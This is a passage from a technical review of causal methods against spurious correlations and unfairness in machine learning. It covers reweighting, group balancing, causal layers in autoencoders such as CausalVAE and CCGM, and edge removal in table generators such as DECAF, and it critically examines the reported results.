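The second step trains a network to compute a summary r(x) of each picture and to predict the label from it. It maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\log p(y\mid r(x))\right]-\lambda\, I\big([y,r(x)];\,z\big)$$

on the balanced data. The first term rewards accurate prediction. I is the mutual information, which is zero when the label and the summary are jointly independent of the nuisance. In the example with the mixed colour, the penalty discourages using the colour, because it depends on the nuisance, but permits using the shape of the digit.

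The table shows accuracy on test data in which the correlation was changed or reversed. In the waterbird data, 90% of the birds had a matching background in training and 10% in the test. The outer 14 pixels on each side of the image served as the nuisance. In the X-ray training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one collection and 90% of the healthy cases from another, and these proportions were reversed in the test data.

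| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting-NuRD | Generative-NuRD | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated numbers | 39% | 58% | 58% | 62% (best linear summary) |
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 68% | 75% (best without colour) |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | about 50% | 90% (trained on unbiased data) |
| Pneumonia | 37% | 61% | 41% | none |

Cropping the border did not help. Ordinary training on cropped pictures scored 65% on waterbirds and 39% on pneumonia, presumably because the background and the traces of the scanner extend into the centre. NuRD uses the border during training to correct for these traces, and afterwards needs only the picture. In a waterbird test with no spurious correlation and no nuisance information, NuRD scored 88% and ordinary training scored 89%, so NuRD reduced accuracy only slightly when there was nothing to correct.

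The experiments compared the method only with ordinary training, so the results don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the penalty. With a stronger penalty (λ = 5 instead of 1), some runs produced models that did no better than guessing. Puli and colleagues also say that the X-ray accuracy is too low for clinical use. The generative version did poorly with 2021 image generators trained on small data sets (3,510 pictures for the waterbirds), and generators have improved greatly since.

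### Weights without a named nuisance

NuRD requires someone to name the nuisance variable. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2021) introduces StableNet, which aims to remove this requirement. If most training pictures of dogs also show water, a network's features for "dog" and "water" will be correlated. StableNet isn't given the irrelevant feature, so it searches for weights for the training pictures that make all the features independent of one another.

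Ordinary covariance would miss many kinds of dependence. If A is symmetric around zero and B = A², their covariance is zero even though A determines B. StableNet therefore passes every feature through several random cosine functions, $\sqrt2\cos(\omega a+\phi)$, and measures the covariances between the results. For n pictures, it chooses positive weights that add up to n and minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert\hat\Sigma_{ij}(w)\big\rVert_F^2$$

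where $\hat\Sigma_{ij}(w)$ is the table of weighted covariances between the transformed versions of features i and j, and the squared norm adds up its squared entries. Training alternates between updating the network with the current weights and updating the weights for the new features. Since a network sees only a small batch of pictures at a time, StableNet keeps a running summary of earlier features and weights to approximate the whole data set.

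Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested StableNet on PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. When one training style was five times as common as each of the others, StableNet averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for ordinary training and 76.1% for the best competitor. On NICO, which shows objects in varied contexts, the figures were 59.8%, 51.7% and 57.6%. But with balanced styles on PACS, StableNet (84.7%) scored slightly lower than RSC (85.2%), a regularisation method that does not reweight the data.

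StableNet achieves these gains without a causal graph, but this means it can't distinguish a spurious correlation from a useful one. It reweights the data to remove the correlation between a dog's ears and its tail as well as the one between the dog and the water. Reweighting to separate the ears from the tail reduces the effective sample size for no benefit.

### Balancing groups without a graph

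When the nuisance takes only a few recorded values, the simplest option is to make all combinations of label and nuisance, called groups, equally common. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of doing this against more complicated methods. Subsampling throws away pictures until every group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting draws pictures from rare groups more often. The strongest competitor, group distributionally robust optimisation (gDRO), gives more weight during training to whichever groups currently have the highest loss.

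The table gives accuracy in the worst group. The tasks are recognising blond hair in celebrity photos (CelebA), telling waterbirds from landbirds, deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another (MultiNLI), and detecting toxic comments (CivilComments).

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
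| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| gDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The smallest group in the waterbird data set has 56 pictures, so subsampling all four groups to that size uses only 224 of the 4,795 available. Even so, subsampling got the best result on that data set. Effective sample size suggests that weighting should do better, since subsampling the X-ray table would leave 200 patients, while weighting gives the equivalent of 360.

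The explanation is that large networks can fit every training example, and weights then have much less effect. Idrissi and colleagues point out that when a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, unregularised logistic regression ends up with the boundary farthest from the nearest points. Giving a point five times the weight doesn't move this boundary, but deleting points can. In their experiments, weakening the regularisation (the limits on how closely a network fits its data) reduced the performance of reweighting by 12 points on average and that of subsampling by only 1.5. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling can reduce the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group contains more extreme points, which push the boundary towards the smaller group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*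 (2026), a software library for correcting differences between data sources, still cites the same contrast between subsampling and reweighting.

MultiNLI is the exception. Its misleading cue is a negation word, which appears in few sentence pairs, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the harm from discarding useful data then outweighs the benefit of removing such a weak cue.

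All the methods rely on group labels in the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points on average. So researchers still have to know which correlation is spurious, even if they don't draw a graph.

Recent papers report similar results. *SAGE* (2026) lists 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each picture individually, so a bird on an ambiguous background can keep a high weight even if it belongs to a common group. It reports the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA among methods that use group labels only for validation. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) detects the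 rare cases automatically and raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. However, the ordinary network that Idrissi and colleagues tuned with group labels had already reached 85.5%, so the size of such gains depends heavily on the baseline.

### Keeping the part of a correlation that is causal

Balancing removes the whole association, even when some of it is real, as may be the case for sex and artery disease. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, estimate how much each recorded attribute affects the label and train the classifier to match that amount. Their method, AutoACER, adds this penalty to the usual loss:

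$$R\sum_i \mathbb E\Big[\big(f(x)-f(x'_i)\big)-\tau_i\Big]^2$$

Here f(x) is the prediction, x′ᵢ is the same input with attribute i changed, τᵢ is the estimated effect of that attribute, and R sets the strength of the penalty. If sex has no effect on the label, changing a patient's apparent sex should not change the prediction. If being male raises the risk by 0.1, the prediction should differ by 0.1.

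The causal graph determines whether the effect τ can be identified from the data. If annotators assign labels by looking only at the input, τ can be computed from how changing the attribute alters the input and how the label depends on the input. τ is also identifiable when the data record every attribute that influences the label, but it may not be if some are unrecorded. Kumar and colleagues prove that in a simple linear case AutoACER needs only the correct ranking of the effects. They report that it reduced reliance on spurious attributes in synthetic text, modified digits and tweets, with similar or better accuracy, even when the effect estimates were noisy. AutoACER needs edited versions of the inputs, so any flaw in the editing affects the penalty.

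### Generators that correct their own weights

The same weights can be used to train a generator. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) generates celebrity faces as they would look if everyone smiled. Training only on smiling faces would over-represent the kinds of people who smile most in the photos. Weighting the smiling faces by 1/propensity corrects this if the propensities are right. Predicting a smiling version of every face also corrects it if the prediction model is right.

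*DoubleGen* combines the two so that only one of them has to be right, a property called double robustness. In the treatment example, suppose a poor model predicts a score of 12 for everyone. We start from 12 and add the weighted errors for the treated patients. The treated young are 40% of all patients and contribute 0.4 × 1.25 × (−2) = −1. The treated old are 10% and contribute 0.1 × 5 × 8 = 4. The total is 15, which is correct. If instead the model were right and the weights wrong, every error would be zero, so the weights would not matter. In the face experiment, *DoubleGen* did about as well as either method alone when both models were good, and better than either when the models were misspecified.

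Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, extend this beyond yes-or-no treatments to doses, lighting conditions and other complicated interventions. Their June 2026 framework, ADIGen, needs no explicit structural causal model. They call its outputs counterfactuals, although these are samples under an intervention and not reconstructions of one particular case. The generator's loss has the same form as the calculation above:

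$$L=\zeta+\alpha\,(\ell-\zeta)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a real outcome, ζ is the average loss on outcomes drawn from a preliminary model, and α is the weight.

ADIGen also learns α without first estimating a probability and dividing by it, which can turn a small error into a huge one. It uses Riesz regression, which for a single treatment a* minimises

$$\mathbb E\left[\alpha(A,X)^2-2\,\alpha(a^*,X)\right]$$

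where A is the treatment each patient received and X holds the patient's characteristics. For the old patients, of whom 20% got the treatment, this expression is 0.2α² − 2α. Its minimum is at α = 5, the same weight as before. One network can learn such weights for many interventions at once.

Kim and colleagues prove that the bound on the generator's excess loss includes the product of the two preliminary models' squared errors. If both errors are 0.1, that term is 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for a generator that relies on the outcome model alone. A further penalty favours relations that stay the same across environments, such as different hospitals. The paper has no experiments, so we don't yet know whether the weights are more stable in practice.

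ADIGen still requires overlap. If doctors treated no old patients, the expression above would be −2α, which has no minimum, so Kim and colleagues assume overlap in their proofs. The recorded characteristics must also include every confounder, as in ordinary inverse propensity weighting. Overlap is harder to satisfy in their extension to videos of several objects, where it must hold for the combination of interventions. If each of three changes occurs independently in a tenth of the clips, all three occur together in one clip in a thousand, and that clip needs a weight of 1,000.

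## Removing an edge inside a learned model: pendulum shadows and school records

When a combination is so rare that one example needs a weight of 1,000, generating new examples may be more practical than reweighting. Removing an edge is one way to keep the bias out of the new examples, but it works only if the influence carried by that edge has no other path through the generator.

### The causal layer in CausalVAE

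Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, put a causal graph inside a variational autoencoder. Each number in the compressed version of a picture, called a code, stands for a named concept, and a causal layer links the codes:

$$z=A^{T}z+\varepsilon=(I-A^{T})^{-1}\varepsilon$$

The encoder computes ε, a list of noise terms, from the picture. The matrix A holds the strength of each arrow, z holds the concepts, and the decoder draws a picture from z. The two-equation model, X := U_X and Y := 3X + U_Y, is a causal layer with a single arrow of strength 3, so z = (ε₁, 3ε₁ + ε₂). A further step recomputes each concept from its parents with a small nonlinear network, so that changing a cause also changes its effects.

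Training requires a label for every concept in every picture. It pulls each code towards its labelled value and fits A to predict the labels from one another, with a penalty that rules out loops.

The main test data are simulated pictures of a pendulum and a light source, which later papers call the sun. The sun's position and the pendulum's angle determine the position and width of the shadow. Yang and colleagues sampled the two causes independently, calculated the shadow by trigonometry, and made about 7,000 pictures with four labels each. When they fixed the pendulum's angle in the trained model, the shadow changed as physics requires. In photos of faces, changing the smile also changed whether the mouth was open, but changing the mouth did not change the smile.

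The labels do more than the graph to make the codes match the concepts. On a 0-to-100 measure of association, CausalVAE scored 95.1 on the pendulum pictures, an autoencoder with the same labels but no graph scored 93.8, and autoencoders without labels scored about 22. On a second simulated data set, which shows water flowing out of a cup, the version without a graph scored slightly higher than CausalVAE (75.5 against 72.1). The graph matters mainly for interventions, because it lets a change to a cause also change its effects.

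### Noise that bypasses the graph

Bhat and colleagues object that ε lets information bypass the graph. Suppose a picture has X = 2 and Y = 6.5. The intended encoding is ε = (2, 0.5), and the arrow supplies the other 6 units of Y. But the encoder receives the whole picture, so it could also output ε = (2, 6.5) while A is zero. The decoder receives z = (2, 6.5) either way and draws the same picture. In the second case, the arrow contributes nothing to Y, so deleting it doesn't change the picture.

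CausalVAE's training discourages this extreme by penalising correlated noise terms and an A that can't predict the labels. But even a partial leak can undermine a cut. When Bhat and colleagues deleted the arrow from the sun to the shadow's position in a trained CausalVAE and then moved the sun, the shadow still moved. They also found that interventions worked properly only when they set a code to 0, the value Yang and colleagues had used in their pendulum demonstration. At other values the pendulum didn't move, and the shadow didn't respond properly to the sun.

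*Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (2024), which combines a causal graph with a diffusion model, also reports that CausalVAE's edits are far less accurate and realistic than those of its own method. The test used handwritten digits in which stroke thickness affects brightness. Both criticisms come from developers of rival methods, but Yang and colleagues gave no measurements of how accurate their edited pictures were.

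### A layer without the leak

Bhat and colleagues' own model, the Causal Counterfactual Generative Model (CCGM), drops ε and splits A into two parts:

$$\hat z=A^{T}z,\qquad A=G+B$$

G holds the arrows between different variables. B is diagonal, with a 1 for each root cause (a variable without parents in the graph) and a 0 for every other variable. For the two-equation model this gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

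If the encoder outputs (2, 6.5), the layer keeps X, discards the encoder's value for Y and recomputes Y as 3X, which gives (2, 6). Changing the 3 to 0 removes the edge and gives (2, 0) without retraining. According to Bhat and colleagues, removing the same edge in CausalVAE requires retraining the whole model with that edge's weight held at zero.

The full version replaces the multiplication with a small network for each variable, $\hat z_i=g_i(A_i\circ z)$, where $A_i\circ z$ keeps the parents of variable i and sets everything else to zero. The first five passes of training fit A to the labels alone to find which variables affect which, and the nonlinear networks are added afterwards. Deleting an arrow fixes the child's input from that parent at 0, which is roughly the parent's average because training pushes the codes towards N(0,1). The child then tends to vary less than it did in the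 original data, as it would with any fixed value in place of the parent.

A drawback of dropping ε is that it removes the 0.5 that made this particular Y differ from 3X, since the parents now determine each effect completely. That works for a shadow, but few things outside physics simulations are so predictable.

### A shadow that ignores the sun

Bhat and colleagues tested two versions of CCGM on the pendulum data. One generates the four labels and passes them to a separate program that draws the picture, and the other generates a greyscale picture directly. In both versions, the shadow moved with the sun before they deleted the arrow from the sun to the shadow's position, and stayed in place afterward. Deleting the arrow from the pendulum's angle had a similar but less visible effect. The shadow's width still responded because the arrows leading to it were intact, so some pictures show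 a shadow with the right width in the wrong place. The evidence is a few rows of pictures, with no measure of error.

Real physics can't produce these pictures, but they could be useful for some tasks, such as training a network to estimate the sun's position from pictures in which the sun is visible. The network can use either the sun or the shadow in the original pictures, but the shadow's position is uninformative in the edited ones, so it has to use the sun. This would help wherever shadows are misleading, for instance on uneven ground, but would hurt when a cloud hides the sun and the shadow is the best evidence left.

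If the task is to predict the shadow, the edited pictures are wrong. In the two-equation model, suppose half of the training data are real and half come from a model without the arrow. The best straight line then has a slope of 1.5, so at X = 2 it predicts 3, while the true average is 6 and the edited average is 0. Edited data can therefore teach a model to ignore a variable, but not how the world behaves when that variable changes. The user has to know beforehand that the link should be ignored.

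A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Causal Structural Hypothesis Testing and Data Generation Models* (Jiang, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2022), kept the correct arrows and measured whether they help with unfamiliar values. The researchers gave a similar layer the true pendulum graph and had it reproduce the four labels. They sorted the records by one variable, trained on three quarters and tested on the quarter at one end. The squared error was 0.26, against 10.27 for an ordinary network of similar size. With a random split, the two errors were about equal (0.03 and 0.02).

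In a related test, graphs with missing arrows had errors between 11.7 and 17.6, but graphs with one or two extra arrows did about as well as the true graph. Some of the advantage may therefore come from giving each variable its own small network rather than from having exactly the right graph. Jiang and colleagues did not test edge removal.

### The school records

The second CCGM experiment used a table based on a randomised trial in US high schools. The trial tested a short programme that teaches students that intelligence can be developed. The real records are confidential, so the organisers of a 2018 workshop simulated a version of them. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) describes the simulated data as covering 10,391 students in 76 schools, and notes that students who expected to succeed were more likely to take part. Such students tend to score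 higher even without the programme, so a raw comparison exaggerates its benefit.

Bhat and colleagues used four variables. Students' expectations and their school's average mindset are the root causes, and each has an arrow to participation and to the achievement score. After training the model, they deleted arrows and compared the scores of participants and non-participants in the generated records. The differences below are in standard deviations of the score.

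| Records | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Original, raw comparison | 0.468 |
| Original, inverse propensity weighting | 0.404 |
| Generated, nothing deleted | 0.680 |
| Generated, influence of expectations removed | 0.240 |
| Generated, influence of school mindset removed | 0.677 |
| Generated, both removed | 0.242 |

The generator first exaggerates the association by almost half, and removing the edge then lowers it to well below the adjusted estimate. Bhat and colleagues treat the drop as a success because it removes the upward bias, and they suggest that the association ends up too low because school mindset still influences it. But removing that influence as well raises the figure by only 0.002.

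The data are simulated, so the true effect is known. Carvalho, Feller and colleagues, who built the data, give it as 0.24 in *Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies* (2019). Their score has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the true effect is about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the result of ordinary weighting. *Propensity Score*, an online tutorial that uses the same 10,391 records with a standardised score, gets similar results of 0.472 for the raw comparison and 0.388 after weighting. CCGM's 0.240 is also in standard deviations, so it is only about 60% of the true effect, even though it matches the published 0.24.

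The graph is part of the problem. It has no arrow from participation to the score, so the two can be associated only through their shared causes. In the original records, expectations correlate at 0.059 with participation and 0.439 with the score, and school mindset correlates at −0.046 with participation and −0.111 with the score. If the mechanisms are linear, these links produce a correlation of about 0.03 between participation and the score, but the actual correlation is 0.221. A generator that followed this graph accurately would show a difference of about 0.06, not 0.680.

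Two design choices probably inflate the figure. The first is leaving out noise, which makes participation and score depend entirely on the same two causes. The second is that Bhat and colleagues counted the 30% of generated students with the highest participation values as participants. In the original records, participation rises only from 27% among students with the lowest expectations to 36% among those with the highest. Selecting the top 30% exaggerates this weak tendency until expectations nearly determine who participates.

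The last row of the table is harder to explain. If "both removed" means that no arrow into the score remains, nothing in the graph connects the score to participation, and the difference should be near zero. A difference of 0.242 suggests that some association still bypasses the graph, which is the fault that CCGM was meant to correct. This difference isn't an estimate of the programme's effect, since the graph contains no such effect.

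### What the user supplied, and what nobody tested

CCGM learns the strengths of its arrows, but the user supplies the labels and decides which variables are root causes. With two root causes and two effects, that decision fixes the direction of every arrow except any between the effects. For the school data, Bhat and colleagues also chose two background variables out of 11 and assumed the graph had the same shape as the pendulum's.

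The experiments did not include training a classifier on the edited pictures or records and testing it on shifted data. They show that removing an edge can change what the generator produces, but not that a downstream model benefits.

Related work has tested classifiers on shifted data using the encoder's codes instead of newly generated examples. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, used pendulum pictures whose background colour was spuriously correlated with the target. They report that codes learned with a causal graph made the classifier more robust. Their method can work with about 100 labelled pictures, but the user must supply at least the causal order of the variables. Fan, Kou and Gao (2023), in *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning*, report a similar benefit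 from a different type of causal layer.

### Learning factors that share a hidden cause

*C-Disentanglement* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different case, in which the factors don't affect one another but have a common cause, or confounder. Its example is a collection of fruit, where the type of fruit affects both colour and shape. Suppose half of the fruit are apples and half are pears, and that 80% of the apples but only 20% of the pears are red. Suppose also that the same percentages are round, and that colour and shape are independent within each type. Then 34% of all the fruit are both red and round, compared with 25% if colour and shape were independent overall. A method can recover colour and shape as separate factors if it requires them to be independent only within each type, but not if it requires independence across the whole collection.

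Their model, cdVAE, uses labels for the suspected confounder C to divide the data into groups. The codes Z for a picture X follow a mixture of normal distributions, one per group:

$$P(Z\mid X)=\sum_{c}\pi_c\,N\big(\mu_c(X),\Sigma_c(X)\big)$$

Here π_c is the weight of group c, and each Σ_c is diagonal, so the codes are independent within a group but can be correlated overall. Unlike CausalVAE, cdVAE does not need a label for each factor. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two, because CausalVAE ties codes to known concepts while cdVAE is meant to discover unknown ones. They also assume that factors never cause one another, which rules out the pendulum data.

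The generalisation test used classifiers trained to recognise the shape of objects in simulated 3D scenes. Colour was tied to shape in half of the training pictures (red objects were cubes, for example), but not in the other half or in the test pictures. Of the two competing methods, β-VAE encourages independence across the whole data set, while CAUSAL-REP allows for a confounder but gets no labels for it.

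| Method | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy without the colour–shape link |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 93.6% | 80.7% |
| CAUSAL-REP | 94.3% | 81.9% |
| cdVAE | 94.6% | 84.4% |

cdVAE still loses about 10 points when the link disappears. Changing the share of linked pictures to 40% or 60% moved the three methods' test accuracy by less than half a point, which is surprising if the link is the main reason for their errors.

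The labels for the confounder account for much of the gain. Without them, cdVAE becomes an ordinary autoencoder and scores 79.2%, less than either competitor. With partial labels, as in the main comparison, it scores 84.5%, and with complete labels 88.2%. The same labels would also have allowed simple rebalancing, since half of the training pictures already had no link between colour and shape. Liu and colleagues did not compare cdVAE with rebalancing, so it is unclear whether their model makes any better use of the labels.

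## Removing edges in a table generator: income and credit records

The columns of a table are already separate variables, so a generator can follow a causal graph without first learning codes from pictures. *DECAF* uses such a generator to remove unfair influences from records about people. It also trains classifiers on the edited data and tests them on real records, which the pendulum experiments did not do.

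Each column's generator works from the values already generated for that column's parents:

$$\hat X_i = G_i(\text{generated parents of } X_i,\ Z_i)$$

Here Z_i is fresh random noise. The user supplies the graph or infers it with a method such as PC or FGES.

When DECAF removes the arrow from sex to income, it gives a stand-in value for sex, called a surrogate, only to the income generator. The finished record keeps the person's original sex. A publisher can therefore use one trained generator to make several tables, each with different arrows removed.

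Random and fixed surrogates can lead to quite different outcomes for people. Suppose 20% of loan applicants belong to one group, and lenders reject 80% of that group's good applications out of prejudice. If the surrogate is drawn at random, every applicant has a 20% chance of being treated as a member of that group, so 16% of all good applications are still rejected, regardless of group. Fixing the surrogate to the favoured group removes these rejections. In a similar experiment, van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (*Supplementary Material for "DECAF"*, 2021) found that both choices removed the direct bias, but that random draws made the generated records less realistic.

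### Three fairness targets

DECAF offers three definitions of fairness, each with its own list of arrows to remove. A is the protected attribute, such as sex, and Y is the outcome.

| Target | Requirement for predictions of Y | Arrows to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness (direct cut) | They don't use A explicitly | Any arrow between A and Y, and one of the two arrows into each common effect of A and Y |
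| Conditional fairness (conditional cut) | They are independent of A among people with the same explanatory factors | Any arrow between Y and a variable that still depends on A once those factors are fixed |
| Demographic parity (parity cut) | They are independent of A | Any arrow between Y and a variable that depends on A |

The direct cut has to account for common effects because they make A informative about Y, just as the wet pavement made rain informative about the sprinkler.

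For the conditional cut, the user has to decide which factors are legitimate explanations. Van Breugel and colleagues contrast two cases. Education affects a person's résumé, which affects job prospects, and most people would accept that. Race affects where a person lives, so a lender that refuses loans in certain postcodes discriminates by race. The chains of arrows look alike, so the user can't tell from the graph which one is fair.

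### The cuts worked through on three variables

Let A be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the noise terms be independent and follow N(0,1):

$$B := A + U_B, \qquad Y := B + 2A + U_Y$$

On average, Y is 0 when A = 0 and 3 when A = 1. The direct arrow contributes 2 to this gap, and the route through B contributes 1. The direct cut replaces A with an independent draw A′ in the equation for Y, which becomes Y := B + 2A′ + U_Y, and the gap falls to 1. The parity cut also replaces B with an independent draw B′, which gives Y := B′ + 2A′ + U_Y and a gap of 0. Neither A nor B then predicts Y, so the best prediction is 1.5 for everyone.

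The next table shows the best linear predictor for each version of the data and how well it performs on real people, for whom the original equations still hold.

| Training data | Prediction | Gap between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B + 2A | 3 | 1 |
| Original without column A | 1.4B + 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Arrow A → Y removed | B + 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Arrows A → Y and B → Y removed | 1.5 | 0 | 4.25 |

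Dropping column A leaves a larger gap than removing its arrow, because B then serves as a partial proxy for A, which raises B's slope from 1 to 1.4.

Removing A → Y and A → B, instead of A → Y and B → Y, would also eliminate the gap in the generated table. But a predictor trained on that table would still learn B + 1, and since B differs between the groups in reality, its predictions for real people would have a gap of 1. DECAF therefore judges fairness on the original distribution and cuts the arrows next to Y.

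A rule can achieve parity and still make useful predictions. The rule B − A + 1.5 uses only the part of B that does not depend on A. It has no gap between the groups, and its error is 3.25 instead of 4.25. The parity cut discards all of B, including this useful part.

### Income records

According to *Bt-GAN* (2024), the Adult data set has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *DECAF* treats sex as the protected attribute and uses a graph from earlier work on discrimination. The direct cut removes the arrow from sex to income. The conditional cut also removes the arrows to income from marital status and relationship. The parity cut removes all of these, plus the arrows to income from occupation, working hours, type of employer and education.

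The table gives results for a neural network trained on each version and tested on real records. The third column shows how much its predictions change when only the person's sex is switched. The parity gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women it predicts to be high earners.

| Training data | AUC | Effect of switching sex | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
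| FairGAN, which uses no causal graph | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| DECAF, no arrows removed | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, sex column dropped before training | 0.769 | 0 | 0.044 |
| DECAF, direct cut | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional cut | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, parity cut | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

After the parity cut, only age, race and native country can affect income in the generator. The cut nearly eliminates the gap, but the AUC falls from 0.781 to 0.672. Some loss is unavoidable because the test labels contain the same bias that the cut removes.

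Dropping the sex column before training does about as well as the direct and conditional cuts. In this experiment, removing arrows is clearly better only for a user who wants almost no gap and accepts lower accuracy.

### Credit records with a known bias

The second experiment avoids biased test labels by adding bias only to the training data. The researchers changed some approvals to denials for one ethnic group in a set of credit applications. They trained classifiers on data generated from the altered records and tested the classifiers against the original decisions, so removing the bias should now improve accuracy.

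van Breugel and colleagues report an AUC of 0.713 for the disadvantaged group without any cut, 0.877 with the direct cut and 0.875 with the parity cut. The parity gap fell from 0.511 to 0.099 and 0.011 respectively. Again, a simpler remedy achieved much of the gain in accuracy. When they dropped the ethnicity column before training ADS-GAN, a generator without a causal graph, its AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.827. However, its parity gap was still 0.413.

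This is the best evidence in the DECAF paper that removing an arrow can help a downstream model, but the conditions were favourable. The added bias ran along a single arrow, and the researchers knew which one. The data set has only 379 records, and the AUC covers only one group of them.

They also tested errors in the graph. Deleting random arrows before training made the generated data worse, while adding or reversing arrows did little harm. But they didn't allow added arrows to create new indirect routes from ethnicity to approval, so we can learn little from the test about mistakes that would affect which arrows to cut.

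### Replication and outside tests

*Replication Study of DECAF* reproduced most of the data-utility results for the income records. Its fairness results generally matched the original pattern, but the numbers were not comparable. The replicators could not reproduce the credit experiment, the one with a known unbiased target, so that experiment lacks independent support. The published code was incomplete, and they had to rewrite or add large sections and change the set-up considerably, which may explain the failure.

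In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) compared DECAF with four other generators on three sets of student records. They judged that DECAF best balanced privacy and fairness, but that its predictive accuracy suffered. Their fairness scale combines three differences between groups in accuracy or error rates, and 1 is the best score. DECAF scored 0.91 on all three data sets, while the real data scored 0.93, 0.86 and 0.87. A classifier that guesses can score well on such a scale because it is equally inaccurate for every group.

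Generators without a causal graph are also competitive. *FairX* (2024) reports that TabFairGAN produced more realistic data than DECAF but did poorly on fairness by race in the Adult data. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) generates tables with simple decision trees and reports large reductions in the parity gap on every data set it uses.

### The same cuts in nine generators

DECAF's design should work with any generator that handles each column separately. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested this in September 2026 with nine generators:

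- Four causal GANs, including DECAF itself.
- Two causal diffusion models, in which a small denoising network replaces each column's generator.
- Three marginals-based generators, which measure how often values occur together in selected pairs of columns and then draw a table that reproduces those counts.

The researchers drew the graphs for the GANs and diffusion models by hand. The marginals-based generators build their own graph with undirected edges, and removing edges prevents them from using certain pairs of columns.

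Six of the nine generators provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. Golob and colleagues ran each of these six at three privacy levels, which together with the other three generators makes 21 configurations. They ran every configuration on two data sets, Adult and COMPAS, the second of which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended within two years. With four settings (no cut and the three cuts), three choices of protected and explanatory attributes, and five random seeds, that comes to 2,520 runs.

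The table shows the parity gap and AUC of classifiers tested on real people. The private generators ran at the middle privacy level.

| Generators and cut | Adult gap | Adult AUC | COMPAS gap | COMPAS AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based, none | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| Marginals-based, direct | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.192 | 0.666 |
| Marginals-based, conditional | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.178 | 0.644 |
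| Marginals-based, parity | 0.103 | 0.640 | 0.168 | 0.626 |
| Causal GAN, none | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
| Causal GAN, direct | 0.144 | 0.762 | 0.216 | 0.649 |
| Causal GAN, conditional | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.219 | 0.620 |
| Causal GAN, parity | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.554 |
| Causal diffusion, none | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| Causal diffusion, direct | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.156 | 0.633 |
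| Causal diffusion, conditional | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
| Causal diffusion, parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |

The cuts transfer, since the average gap shrinks or stays the same in every case. Golob and colleagues report an average drop in AUC of about 0.07 for the conditional cut and 0.15 for the parity cut, and conclude that causal diffusion gives the fairest data. But on Adult, the parity cut lowers causal diffusion's AUC from 0.805 to 0.493, which is no better than guessing, so the small remaining gap of 0.025 comes from a classifier that has learned nothing useful. The average drop doesn't show this, partly because it includes COMPAS, where the AUC starts at about 0.65 and can fall by only 0.15 before reaching chance.

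Because a useless classifier can look fair, Golob and colleagues excluded runs in which the AUC was 0.6 or lower before any cut, but they did not apply the same filter after the cuts. On Adult, the parity cut removes roughly equal shares of the gap and of the AUC above 0.5, about half of each for the marginals-based generators and nearly 90% of each for the causal GANs. The conditional cut on marginals-based generators is a better trade-off, removing 41% of the gap and 19% of the AUC above 0.5. It is also meant to leave some gap, because it permits differences that run through the explanatory factors.

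In Golob and colleagues' experiments on Adult, the direct cut reduced the parity gap by only 0.02 for the causal GANs and not at all for causal diffusion. In the original DECAF experiment, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.054. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Golob and colleagues used different graphs and some of their runs protected race and native country as well as sex. But we would expect a small effect if marital status and occupation still carry information about sex.

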